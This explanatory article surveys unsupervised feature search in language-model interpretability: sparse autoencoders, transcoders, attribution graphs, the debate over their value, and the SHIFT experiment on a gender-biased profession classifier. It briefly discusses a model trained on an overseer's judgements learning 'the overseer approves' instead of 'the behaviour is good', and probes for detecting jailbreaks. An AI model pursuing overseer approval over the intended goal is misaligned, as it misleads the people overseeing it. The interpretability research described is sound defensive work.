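# Cases where unsupervised feature search surfaced causes researchers had not hypothesized

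## What makes a search unsupervised and a cause unanticipated

Interpretability researchers examine the activity inside neural networks to learn how the networks produce their outputs. Most of this work concerns language models. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, passes them through a stack of layers, and produces a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The numbers at each stage are the model's activations. They contain everything that led the model to favor one token over another, but nobody can read them directly.

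Unsupervised feature search is one way of making a model's activations readable. Without being given a list of concepts to look for, a learning algorithm breaks the activations into a large set of features, which are directions or units that are active on some inputs and that people can often describe in words. Researchers then rank the features by how much each one affects a chosen output. The method is attractive because a cause nobody had thought to test may rank near the top. Researchers have run such searches on models including a classifier that sorts biographies by profession and a chatbot writing rhymed couplets. There is disagreement about how often the results are a real surprise, and judging this requires knowing which parts of the search are automatic and which parts people supply.

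### Why researchers stopped reading single neurons

Neurons, the obvious units to study in a network, are hard to interpret because most are polysemantic. Each polysemantic neuron takes part in many seemingly unrelated functions (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*). The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them.

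Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, give an example from Pythia-70M, a small open language model. One neuron was active at the beginnings and ends of sentences, and more strongly on any token containing capital letters or digits. They also asked machine-learning researchers to rate the interpretability of randomly chosen neurons and features from 0 to 100. The features, which were learned by the method described below, averaged 52.8, clearly higher than the neurons' 32.6 but still well short of fully interpretable.

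The case against neurons has since weakened. Earlier comparisons used the output of each layer's multilayer perceptron (MLP, the part of a layer that processes each token position separately), where the network has already mixed its neurons together. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead used the neurons' values before this mixing. The set of units needed to account for verb agreement shrank by a factor of about 100, and with a better scoring method, about 200 neurons gave near-perfect results. This shows that a few neurons can account for a behaviour, but a person may still be unable to name what each one stands for. The paper did find small groups of neurons with readable roles, such as mapping a city to its state.

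### Learning features without labels

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few features drawn from a large set. For an activation $\mathbf{x}$ it produces

$$\mathbf{x} = \underbrace{\sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{v}_i + \mathbf{b}}_{\hat{\mathbf{x}}} + \boldsymbol{\epsilon}(\mathbf{x})$$

where $\mathbf{v}_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is how active that feature is on this input, $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant offset and $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$ is whatever the sum fails to capture. Training makes two quantities small at once:

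$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i(\mathbf{x})|$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which every active feature increases, so training favors solutions that use few features. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much sparsity counts relative to accuracy. Some newer SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the $K$ largest activations. Both designs are unsupervised in the sense that training uses no concept labels.

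Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) note in *Position* that a large body of text covers many concepts, but any one sentence contains only a few. Sparsity pushes the SAE towards the same pattern, which is a reason to expect readable features. Marks and colleagues gave their SAEs 64 features for every number in the activation and trained them on about 2 billion tokens of general text. The leftover $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$ still accounted for 1 to 15% of the variance, so a search over these features misses part of what the model computes.

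An SAE describes the activations at one place in the model. It is less helpful for tracing how an early feature brings about a later one, because an MLP with its thousands of neurons sits in between. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, addressed this with the transcoder. Its loss has the same two parts, but the target is different:

$$\mathcal{L}_{TC} = \lVert \text{MLP}(\mathbf{x}) - \text{TC}(\mathbf{x}) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert \mathbf{z} \rVert_1$$

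The transcoder takes the MLP's input and has to reproduce its output using a sparse set of feature activations $\mathbf{z}$. Because it stands in for the MLP, the direct influence of one feature on a later one at the same token is the earlier feature's activation multiplied by a weight that is the same for all inputs. These weights can also show which tokens contribute most to a feature. For one feature in GPT-2 small, the top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", so the team interpreted it as a feature for surnames, mainly Polish ones. Transcoder features seem no harder to interpret than SAE features. In a blind comparison, the team found a clear pattern in 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 SAE features.

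In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads from one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. This shortens the chains of features a researcher has to follow. The largest version the Anthropic team trained for the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features.

### Measuring what a feature does

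With thousands or millions of features in hand, researchers need a score that says which ones matter for a given output. Marks and colleagues use the indirect effect: the change in an output measure when one internal component takes another value and the rest of the computation runs on. Their example is verb agreement. After "The teacher" a model should continue with "is", and after "The teachers" with "are". The output measure is

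$$m = \log P(\text{are}) - \log P(\text{is})$$

and the indirect effect of a component $a$ is

$$\text{IE} = m(x_{\text{clean}} \mid \text{do}(a = a_{\text{patch}})) - m(x_{\text{clean}})$$

Here $x_{\text{clean}}$ is "The teacher", and $a_{\text{patch}}$ is the value that the component has on "The teachers".

In an invented example, a feature's activation is 0 on "The teacher" and 4 on "The teachers". On "The teacher", the unaltered model gives $m = -3$, which makes "is" about twenty times as likely as "are". A researcher reruns the model on "The teacher", sets only this feature to 4 and lets everything after it recompute. Now $m = -1$, and "is" is less than three times as likely as "are". The indirect effect is $-1 - (-3) = 2$. The feature evidently carries information about grammatical number that the model uses when it picks a verb.

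Doing this exactly takes a separate run for every feature. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) gives a sense of the scale: in Gemma-2-2B, a Google model that is small by current standards, between about 10,700 and 31,100 features per example have a nonzero score. So researchers use the slope of $m$ as a shortcut:

$$\widehat{\text{IE}} = \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\right|_{a = a_{\text{clean}}} \times (a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}})$$

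This estimate takes two forward passes and one backward pass through the model for all features together. If the slope at the starting point in the invented example is 0.6, the estimate is $0.6 \times 4 = 2.4$, slightly above the true 2 because the slope flattens along the way. Marks and colleagues mostly used a version that needs more computation, which averages the slope at ten points between the two values. If that average is 0.5, the estimate is exactly 2. They found the single-slope version generally accurate, except in the earliest parts of the model, where it was too low.

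In one such ranking, for sentences like "The athlete that the managers like", where a clause separates the subject from its verb, the team kept the 86 features and error terms above a cutoff. Some features detected the number of the subject, others detected where the interrupting clause began, and others promoted singular or plural verbs. This is a sensible but partial account of how one might do the task, since those 86 units recovered only about a fifth of the model's performance.

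Ablation removes a feature's contribution by setting it to zero or to its average over some dataset. It is useful when a prompt has no natural counterpart to supply a value, in which case zero replaces $a_{\text{patch}}$ in the formula. Setting a feature to zero is easier, but it can put the model in a state that no real text would produce. Using the average partly fixes this. Researchers also ablate many features at once by keeping a chosen set, replacing everything else with its average, and measuring how much of the behaviour remains. The figure of a fifth comes from this kind of test.

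Steering means adding to or subtracting from a model's activations along a chosen direction while it runs. Ablation tests whether the model needs a feature, while steering can show whether increasing or decreasing the feature changes the output as expected from its label. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a sentence asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model completed it with "Austin". When they suppressed a group of features they had labelled "Texas" and switched on another group labelled "California", the model answered "Sacramento".

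An attribution graph shows which features influenced other features and the output for one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues compute it in a replacement model, an interpretable version of the original model in which transcoder features replace the MLPs. Each arrow's weight is the activation of the source feature times its linear effect on the target. Error nodes account for the difference between the two models, and pruning removes the nodes with little influence, typically nine in ten. For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completed with "DAG", the graph showed separate paths from the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features for writing their initials. Because the graph describes the replacement model, it is a hypothesis about the original, which the team tests by steering or suppressing features in the original. The method initially took as given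 which earlier tokens the attention layers draw information from. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later added an explanation of that step.

### What people still supply

The word "unsupervised" covers the learning of the features. A good deal of human judgement surrounds it:

- Someone picks the behaviour. Marks and colleagues automated even this in one experiment, by clustering snippets of text according to Pythia-70M's internal state, and obtained thousands of candidate behaviours. They still set the rules, for example by keeping only tokens that the model predicted correctly and with confidence.
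- Someone writes or selects the prompts, and these limit what can turn up. With paired prompts, only features whose activation differs between the two can score at all. "The teacher" and "The teachers" differ in number and nothing else, so the search can reveal how the model handles number but will hardly reveal that something else matters too. Attribution graphs have a blind spot of their own: by default they show only active features. A researcher who suspects that a suppressed feature is important has to put it in by hand.
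- Someone defines the output measure and the cutoff. A different pair of verbs, or a lower threshold, gives a different list.
- People name the features, sometimes with a language model's help. Ameisen and colleagues labelled theirs mostly by hand and also grouped them by hand, because no automated grouping they tried was good enough. They report mistakes. They took one feature, active when a number ending in 6 meets a number ending in 9 in an addition, for a feature about sums ending in 5. Since the "cause" that a paper announces is the name and not the numbered unit, an error here changes the discovery itself.
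- The researchers choose what to publish. Lindsey and colleagues are open about this: the cases they highlight are successes, and their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Unsupervised feature search does not require researchers to supply a list of candidate causes, whereas older methods require them to choose a concept first. A probe is a small classifier that learns from labelled examples to detect a concept in a model's activations. To find out whether a model represents the fact that someone is a basketball player, a researcher must first think of that category and then collect names of people who do and do not belong to it. A concept vector is a direction that researchers construct from examples of a concept they have already chosen.

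Marks and colleagues write that earlier fine-grained methods "demand that researchers begin with the answer". As a comparison, they built a method of this kind for a classifier that separates nurses from professors. They chose twenty keywords, including "hospital", "triage", "tenure" and "sabbatical", and described every biography by its similarity to each. The method can report only mixtures of these words. Because gender is not one of them, the method could not have identified it as a cause, however much the classifier relied on it.

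### When a cause counts as unanticipated

Peng and colleagues call a concept "unknown" when the researcher could not have specified beforehand that it was the answer to the question at hand. Everyone knows what surprise is, for example, but a researcher may not know that it predicts how many people click on a headline. This definition is more useful than one that requires a concept no human has ever had, because almost everything these searches find is a familiar idea, such as gender, rhyme or the last digit of a sum.

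Causes can be unanticipated to different degrees. A finding is graded "contrary to a stated guess" when the researchers say they expected a different cause. The rhyming case belongs here because Lindsey and colleagues write that they initially expected the model to improvise its rhymes. A finding is graded "no guess stated" when the concept is familiar but the researchers had not named it as the cause, and "expected" when they knew or suspected the cause before they searched. Gender in the profession classifier was expected because the dataset that Marks and colleagues used came with gender labels, and they had selected the training examples so that gender predicted profession perfectly.

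These grades depend heavily on what researchers write about their own expectations, usually after they have the result. A stated guess at least commits the team to a position. The lack of one is weaker evidence, since a team may have had a strong hunch and not reported it. The "no guess stated" grade therefore probably includes some findings that surprised nobody.

A finding can be unanticipated by the researchers who make it without being new to the field. Lindsey and colleagues found planning that overturned their own guess, but they acknowledge earlier evidence of planning in language models. When Ameisen and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers, they found parallel rules of thumb that Nikankin and colleagues had already described from a study of neurons, though the links between those rules were new.

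## Two views of what feature search discovers

Interpretability researchers broadly agree on how feature search works but disagree about its value. Some hold that it finds causes nobody could have listed as candidates. Others reply that researchers guided or selected the best-known findings, or that a simpler method would have found them too. The disagreement sharpened in early 2025, when sparse autoencoders did worse than ordinary methods in two large comparisons and Google DeepMind's interpretability team shifted its effort to other work.

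### The case for discovery

Marks and colleagues object to methods that require a theory in advance, and they also criticise the older alternative, which explains a behaviour through large components such as a whole MLP. That approach needs no prior theory, but each component has many functions, so locating the responsible one explains little. Feature search is meant to give a detailed explanation without requiring a theory first.

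In their account, this matters most when data alone cannot reveal the cause. Suppose a developer trains a model on an overseer's judgements. "The overseer approves" and "the behaviour is good" may then predict the training labels equally well, and more data of the same kind will not show which one the model has learned. The first signal is a problem because nobody intended it. Only a person can judge whether a signal was intended, and only after someone has found and described it.

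Marks and colleagues made this case in 2024, before the large comparisons. Peng and colleagues, writing in 2026, had to explain the negative results. They distinguish tasks that start from an already specified concept from tasks that produce a concept as output, and they place the negative results in the first group and the successes in the second. The first group includes detecting whether a text mentions dogs, making a chatbot less sycophantic and removing a model's knowledge of bioweapons. The second includes finding which concepts predict clicks on a headline, or which ones a model represents after writing the first line of a couplet.

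They also explain why SAEs should do badly when the concept is known. An SAE reconstructs a model's activations imperfectly, so a classifier that reads the activations directly has more information. For steering, the alternative is to ask the chatbot for the behavior, and developers have already trained chatbots to follow requests. Neither advantage helps a person who does not know which concept to ask about. That person needs a set of candidates small enough to search and varied enough to contain the answer, and an SAE supplies one.

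Errors also matter less in discovery than in detection. A feature often stays inactive on some texts that contain its concept, and in a detection task each miss is a wrong answer. In discovery, a researcher only needs to get an idea from the feature. People or a language model can then label the texts for that idea without using the feature, and check whether the labels predict the outcome. This is a good defence against false leads, but it doesn't help find causes for which the SAE has no feature.

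Peng and colleagues cite some encouraging results for SAEs on known concepts and do not claim that SAEs are useless for them. They also concede that a researcher who considers steering and similar tasks the important ones could accept their whole argument and still see no reason to work on SAEs.

### Hypotheses from text data

Their main example from outside the study of models' internals is *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a method for finding features of a text that predict an outcome, such as how many people click on it. The same five people wrote the 2026 position paper, so this example is not independent confirmation.

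The team first trains an SAE on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarise whole texts. It then fits a regression that predicts the outcome from the SAE features, with a penalty that sets most coefficients to zero, and keeps the 20 features whose coefficients are not zero. Finally, a language model compares texts on which a feature is strongly active with texts on which it is weakly active, and proposes a description, such as "mentions being surprised or shocked", as a hypothesis. The SAE learns its features without using the outcome.

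A short piece of mathematics connects a feature to its description. Let $Z$ be 1 when the feature is active, $\hat{Z}$ be 1 when the text contains the described concept, and $Y$ be the outcome, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The separation score is the gap in average outcome between texts with and without the concept:

$$S(\hat{Z}) = \left| E[Y \mid \hat{Z}=1] - E[Y \mid \hat{Z}=0] \right|$$

The same formula with $Z$ gives the feature's own score. Movva and colleagues prove that the two scores can differ by at most

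$$\delta = \frac{1 - \min\{\text{recall}, \text{precision}\}}{\min\{\Pr[\hat{Z}=0], \Pr[Z=0]\}}$$

where precision is how often the feature is active when the concept is present, and recall is how often the concept is present when the feature is active. So a predictive feature with an accurate description yields a predictive concept.

In an invented example, headlines on which a feature is active win 60% of their comparisons and the rest win 45%, a gap of 0.15. If precision and recall are both 0.95, and the feature and the concept are each absent from 95% of headlines, then $\delta$ is about 0.05 and the concept's gap must be at least 0.10. If precision and recall fall to 0.84, $\delta$ rises to about 0.17, and the theorem no longer guarantees that the concept's gap is above zero. In the team's own tests, the descriptions averaged 0.84 on a combined measure of precision and recall. The theorem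 therefore guarantees little for effects of this size, and the case for the method depends on testing the descriptions on new data.

The team tested the hypotheses on three datasets. The first held pairs of headlines from the website Upworthy, which had shown visitors one of the two at random. The second held Yelp restaurant reviews with their star ratings, and the third held speeches in the US Congress with the speaker's party. Each method proposed 20 hypotheses per dataset. A language model then labelled unseen texts for each concept, and the team counted the hypotheses that remained statistically significant when all 20 were included in one regression, after a correction for multiple tests.

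| Method | Headlines | Yelp | Congress | Total of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 15 | 15 | 15 | 45 |
| NLParam, a network trained on the outcome whose units a language model describes | 5 | 11 | 8 | 24 |
| BERTopic, which groups similar texts into topics | 1 | 12 | 10 | 23 |
| HypoGeniC, which prompts a language model with labelled examples | 3 | 12 | 5 | 20 |

Three computational scientists rated the significant hypotheses for the headlines and congressional speeches, and by majority vote found 24 of the SAE method's 30 helpful. On the speeches, the SAE method cost $1.29 and took 18 minutes, while NLParam cost about $70 and took 15 hours on a smaller sample.

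The size of the SAE's own contribution is less clear. When the team removed the SAE and kept the rest of the procedure, the best variant still produced 30 significant hypotheses, more than any of the three rival methods, so part of the lead comes from how the team selected and described features. The SAE raised the count to 45 and made the descriptions more specific. The comparison also used GPT-4o and a smaller version of it, at early-2025 prices. Language models have improved much since then, and prompting one directly might now do better.

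All 15 hypotheses about headlines stayed significant after the team controlled for five that an earlier study had proposed for the same data. The team generated a larger set for the speeches, of which 33 were significant, and 28 of those stayed significant after controlling for 300 phrases that economists had already linked to one party or the other. These results show that the hypotheses add something to the published work, but not that they would have surprised anyone. Earlier research had found that emotionally intense words attract clicks, and "being surprised, shocked, or unprepared" is a more precise version of that idea. No one recorded a guess beforehand, so these findings belong under "no guess stated".

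The method finds predictors, which need not be causes. Mentioning illegal immigration predicts that a speaker is a Republican, but talking about it does not make anyone a Republican. The headline data come closer to a causal test because Upworthy assigned headlines at random, so a difference in clicks within a pair comes from the wording. But two headlines for one story usually differ in several ways. One that expresses surprise may also be longer or hold back the ending, and the regression can correct only for concepts it includes. To isolate the effect of surprise, someone would have to run a new experiment with pairs of headlines that differ only in whether they express it.

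*Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) partly addresses this problem by changing the second step so that feature selection accounts for other variables the researcher names. This helps only with alternative explanations the researcher has already thought of, which is a limitation for a method meant to go beyond researchers' own ideas.

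### The case for simpler methods

The sceptics' evidence begins with *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether SAE features help to detect things. The test covered 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a name belonged to a basketball player or whether a headline had run on the front page. The researchers criticised earlier successes for each studying a single example in detail, with comparison methods of uneven quality. They used many tasks so that one lucky result could not decide the outcome.

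For each task, the team ran a model, mainly Google's Gemma-2-9B, on every text and recorded its activations at the last token. Baseline classifiers used these activations directly, while the SAE classifiers used the 16 or 128 features whose average activity differed most between the two classes. They expected the SAE to help most under difficult conditions, since features that correspond to concepts should make it easier to learn from few or faulty examples.

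For most comparisons, the researchers imagined a practitioner who picks whichever method does best on validation data, and tested whether making SAE classifiers available improved the score on separate test data. With plentiful, balanced data, the practitioner picked an SAE classifier for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score fell slightly. Adding SAE classifiers did not help when data was scarce or unbalanced either. For data with wrong labels, the researchers compared one SAE classifier directly with logistic regression, a standard linear method, and again found no advantage.

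When the test texts differed in kind from the training texts, the SAE classifiers often did worse than logistic regression. One task was to recognise the phrase "living room". On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best feature scored 0.99 on English prompts but only 0.64 after the team translated them into French. The feature was not active on the French phrase, so the label "mentions of living rooms" would be too broad.

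The team also ran into an unfair comparison that it thinks may have misled others. On a sample of 60 tasks, the SAE classifiers' win rate rose from about 2% to nearly 20% when they used every token in the text and the baselines used only the last one. When the baselines also used every token, the win rate fell to 8.7%. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers wrote that they had wanted SAEs to win, and that they had repeatedly been fooled by promising results until they found a strong baseline.

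In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested detection and steering on 500 concepts. For detection, they generated texts with and without each concept. According to Peng and colleagues' summary, four baselines beat the SAE, including logistic regression and asking a language model whether the concept was present. For steering, Wu and colleagues found the feature that best predicted the concept and increased it while the model answered a user's question. A language model then judged whether the answer was fluent, addressed the question and included the concept. Prompting and fine-tuning (further training on examples) both did better than the SAE. Every method in this comparison received the concept at the start, so the result is weak evidence about how well a method finds a concept nobody has named.

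In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that they were making basic SAE research a lower priority. They had tried to detect users with harmful intent, including those who disguised their requests with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). A linear probe on the model's activations was almost perfect, even on jailbreaks absent from its training data. A classifier using one SAE feature could not fit even the training data. A classifier using about 20 features fit the training data but did distinctly worse than the probe on new jailbreaks. Retraining the SAE partly on chat data closed about half the gap.

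The team also based its decision on the other negative results and on how few successes had beaten a proper baseline outside niche or contrived settings. It reasoned that if SAEs were a large advance, convincing uses should not be so hard to find. It also thought the field had invested in them too heavily. These judgements are not fully independent of the 113-task study, because Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda were authors of both.

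In the announcement, the DeepMind team still expected SAEs to help with exploratory debugging of puzzling behaviour, and it listed generating hypotheses from text among the uses that showed some promise. Lewis Smith and Nanda later supervised a project of that sort, *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders*, which presents the "large hypothesis space" of SAEs as an advantage. It found, for example, that the chatbot Grok 4 was more careful than other leading models to state its assumptions. On the narrower question of whether SAEs help generate hypotheses, some of the best-known sceptics and the advocates are fairly close.

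### When a baseline finds it too

The distinction between known and unknown concepts explains most, but not all, of the negative results. Besides their 113 detection tasks, Kantamneni and colleagues used SAE features to look for faults in datasets. SAEs should have the advantage in that kind of work, because the concept is an output of the search.

One task was to distinguish texts written by people from texts written by ChatGPT. A single feature scored 0.82, although it was active mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The team checked the last token of each text and found that the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. A classifier could therefore do well on this dataset without learning anything about style. The team then ran the plain logistic regression classifier over 2.8 million tokens of general text and found that it was also most active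 on punctuation.

A second dataset labelled sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. One feature seemed to conflict with the labels, and many of the sentences where they conflicted were indeed ungrammatical. The majority vote of three language models differed from the original label on a quarter of 1,000 sentences. Logistic regression also identified mislabelled sentences, but the single feature did considerably better on the sentences where the vote and the label differed.

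These two cases are the best evidence that simpler tools can make the same discoveries, but in both, the team first found the problem with an SAE and tried the baseline only once it knew what to look for. The baseline's output does point to punctuation, but it is unclear whether anyone would have thought to run that check without the SAE result. The DeepMind team similarly used SAE features to notice formatting differences between its harmful and harmless prompts, such as a tendency to end in brackets, and judged that it could plausibly have found these without SAEs given more time.

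Kantamneni and colleagues also acknowledge that SAEs have an advantage in principle. A plain classifier gives one direction that combines everything useful for the task, while an SAE can separate many contributing features and rank them. This matters little when one crude signal dominates, as the full stop did, but would matter more for a behaviour with several causes.

Later work has not settled the question. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the linguistic cues it found with SAE features make strong classifiers for telling machine-written from human text. As with the full stops, such cues can classify well because of how someone assembled the data. The interpretability company Goodfire, which has an interest in the answer, argues in *rakuten sae probes for pii detection* that the negative evaluations used clean, well-labelled data and may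 underestimate SAEs in practice. But Kantamneni and colleagues tested scarce data, wrong labels and changes in the kind of text, so the objection fits their study poorly.

SAEs also leave out information, which is a more serious problem for the advocates. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2026 paper, reports tests of four SAE designs on artificial data built from known features. Three of the designs recovered only 7 to 9% of those features while accounting for about 71% of the variance. Real activations may behave differently, but the DeepMind team saw something similar in a real model. Probes trained on the SAE's reconstruction detected harmful intent less well than probes trained on the original activations, which suggests that the SAE had discarded relevant information. Peng and colleagues use this kind of loss to explain poor detection, but it should also limit discovery.

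### Where the views part

Four disagreements remain, and evidence on one often leaves the others untouched.

Whether the causes were unanticipated depends on whose expectations count. Peng and colleagues require only that the researcher could not have named the concept as the answer beforehand. A sceptic will ask whether an experienced analyst would have tried it within an hour, and such an analyst might well check punctuation at the end of a text. Researchers could settle this by writing down a prediction before the search. Comparing the results with earlier publications cannot settle it, because people do not publish every guess.

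Feature search does not by itself show that the features are causes. With text data, it finds features that predict an outcome, and testing whether they cause it requires a new experiment. Inside a model, researchers can change a feature and observe the output, which is much stronger evidence of causation than prediction alone. Even then, the feature may do more or less than its label suggests, and a second SAE trained on the same model may divide the activity differently.

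The two sides also disagree about whether simpler tools would find the same causes. In a fair comparison, researchers using either method would start without knowing the answer and have the same amount of time. The punctuation and grammar cases did not meet these conditions. Audits in which one team plants a cause in a model and others search for it come closer to meeting them.

The two views also differ on how often the search finds something unanticipated. The 113 tasks are a broad sample, but they test detection, not whether a finding was unanticipated. The 45 significant hypotheses out of 60 give a rate of successful prediction, but nobody knows how many of the 45 would have surprised a specialist. Most reports of the celebrated cases from inside models omit the number of searches that led nowhere. Lindsey and colleagues did report satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts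 they tried, but a satisfying insight can still be one the researcher expected.

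## Gender in a profession classifier: a cause found without labels but known in advance

Marks and colleagues tried out their argument for feature search on a small classifier that was meant to recognise professions but had mostly learned to recognise gender. Their method is called SHIFT, for Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming. A spurious signal predicts the right answer in the training data but has nothing to do with the task. SHIFT searches for the features a classifier relies on, and a person then reads them and ablates those they consider irrelevant. Marks and colleagues claim that this works "even without knowing what those signals are in advance".

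SHIFT removed most of the classifier's dependence on gender without anyone using gender labels to choose the features. It is harder to say that SHIFT discovered this dependence, because the team had picked gender as the spurious signal before the search began.

Most methods for this problem need some examples where the spurious signal and the intended one disagree, such as biographies of male nurses. Such examples don't exist if, say, one hospital supplied every scan of a sick patient and another supplied every scan of a healthy one. Marks and colleagues wanted a method for this situation, so they built an extreme version of it.

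### From 67 features to 12

The team took two subsets from Bias in Bios, a public dataset of professional biographies labeled by profession and gender. The ambiguous set contains only male professors and female nurses, so a classifier that uses only profession and one that uses only gender give identical answers on it. The balanced set has equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses.

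The classifier is a logistic regression that labels each biography "professor" or "nurse". To train it, the team ran the biographies through Pythia-70M, averaged the activations near the end of the model over all tokens, and fit the regression to those averages, leaving Pythia-70M unchanged. They chose the training settings to get a good classifier from the ambiguous set, rather than to make SHIFT look good.

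The search then ranked SAE features by their effect on the classifier's accuracy. The output measure was

$$m = -\log C(y \mid x)$$

where $C(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct profession $y$ for biography $x$. A biography has no natural counterpart of the "teacher" and "teachers" kind, so the team estimated the effect of setting each feature to zero.

Suppose the classifier gives a nurse's biography a probability of 0.9 for "nurse", and the probability drops to 0.6 without a certain feature. Then $m$ rises from about 0.11 to 0.51, so the feature's effect is about 0.4. The team summed each feature's effects over all the tokens in a biography, averaged the totals over biographies, and kept the 67 features above a cutoff of 0.1. The search needed the profession labels but had no access to gender labels.

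Next, the researchers examined each of the 67 features, looking at the passages of general text on which it was most active and at the tokens whose probability changed most when they ablated it. They used this to decide whether the feature was relevant to telling a professor from a nurse. One feature was active on female-related words in biographies of women and made words like "husband" and "née" more likely, so they marked it for removal. They kept another that was active on "RN" and "nurse". Many of the 67 detected gendered pronouns or names, and only a few had to do with professions, including one for nursing and one for science and academia. The researchers judged 55 features irrelevant and kept 12.

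They then set the 55 features to zero inside Pythia-70M and reran the logistic regression classifier without changing its weights. As an optional last step, they retrained the classifier on the ambiguous set with the 55 features still at zero.

### What ablation did to the classifier

Marks and colleagues scored every version on the balanced set:

| Classifier | Profession accuracy (%) | Gender accuracy (%) | Worst group (%) |
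|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| Neuron skyline | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Feature skyline | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Oracle | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

Gender accuracy is how often the output matches the person's gender if one reads "professor" as "man" and "nurse" as "woman". A classifier that ignores gender should score about 50%. The worst-group figure is the lowest profession accuracy among the four groups.

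Since the four groups are equal in size, the first two columns reveal who suffers from the errors. Let $s$ be the accuracy for people who fit the training pattern (male professors and female nurses) and $c$ the accuracy for those who break it. Then profession accuracy is $P = (s + c)/2$ and gender accuracy is $G = (s + 1 - c)/2$, which gives

$$s = P + G - \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad c = P - G + \tfrac{1}{2}$$

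The original classifier correctly classified 99.3% of the people who fit the pattern ($s$) and 24.5% of the rest ($c$). After SHIFT, $s$ was 92.5% and $c$ was 84.5%, so ablation lowered accuracy by about 7 points on the first group and raised it by 60 on the second.

Retraining on the ambiguous set could have restored the classifier's reliance on gender, because gender still predicted profession there as well as before. Instead, gender accuracy fell a little further, to 52.0. This suggests that the ablation left little gender information that the classifier could easily use.

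A "skyline" is a comparison that uses information SHIFT would not have in practice. For the feature skyline, the team ablated the 55 features in the circuit that mattered most for gender accuracy on the balanced set, instead of relying on human judgement. SHIFT matched the skyline on profession accuracy and did about as well on gender accuracy, so the researchers' reading of the features was about as good a guide as the gender labels. The comparison on the worst group, where SHIFT looks much better, is doubtful because the first two figures for the feature skyline imply that no group can score below about 68%, but the reported figure is 62.9%. That figure may come from a different sample or be a mistake.

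The team also wanted to run SHIFT on neurons but gave up because it could interpret essentially none of the neurons that the search returned. One was active on tokens starting with a capital letter and negative on many other tokens with no visible common theme. A person can't tell whether such a neuron is relevant to profession. Outside raters also found the neurons hard to interpret. On a scale of 0 to 100, they gave the top 30 neurons for this task an average interpretability of 36.0, compared with 81.5 for the top 30 features. The team instead built the neuron skyline, which ablates 55 neurons chosen with the help of the balanced set. Even with this advantage, it did much worse than SHIFT. This result may understate how well neurons can work, since they did much better in later work by Arora and colleagues.

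The oracle is a classifier trained on the balanced set with the correct labels. SHIFT with retraining matches its profession accuracy and comes within three points of its worst-group accuracy.

The concept bottleneck, a method built on twenty keywords, reduced gender accuracy from 87.4 to 60.1 and nearly tripled the worst-group figure without identifying gender as a cause. Someone who knows what the classifier should use can restrict it to that without learning what it used before. A large drop in gender accuracy is therefore not enough to show that anyone has discovered what the classifier was relying on.

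### Who knew about gender

The finding is graded "expected" because the team built the ambiguous set around gender. The same researchers later read the 67 features, so they already knew what was wrong with the classifier when they chose which features to remove. They then measured success with gender labels.

The claim about not knowing the signals in advance can mean that nobody has to give the method the signal. The experiment supports this reading. The search got no gender labels, no list of gendered words and no biographies of male nurses, yet features for gender made up much of the resulting list. The claim can also mean that a person who had never thought of gender would have learned that gender was the problem. The experiment did not test this, because it included no such person.

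Knowing the answer in advance could have helped in more than one way. Someone who expects gender to be the cause will recognise a feature for women's first names at once, and may also be quicker to attribute ambiguous features to gender. For example, a feature for words about caring for others could help distinguish nursing from other professions, or it could reflect how people write about women. Someone who already blames gender for the classifier's errors has a reason to remove that feature, while someone with no hypothesis might well keep it.

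A real user would also have trouble knowing when to stop, because they would have only biographies of male professors and female nurses. Going by the figures above, the original classifier is right on 99.3% of new biographies of this kind and the SHIFT version on 92.5%, so SHIFT would look like a mistake. Its large improvement is visible only on the balanced set, and building that set requires knowing which variable to balance.

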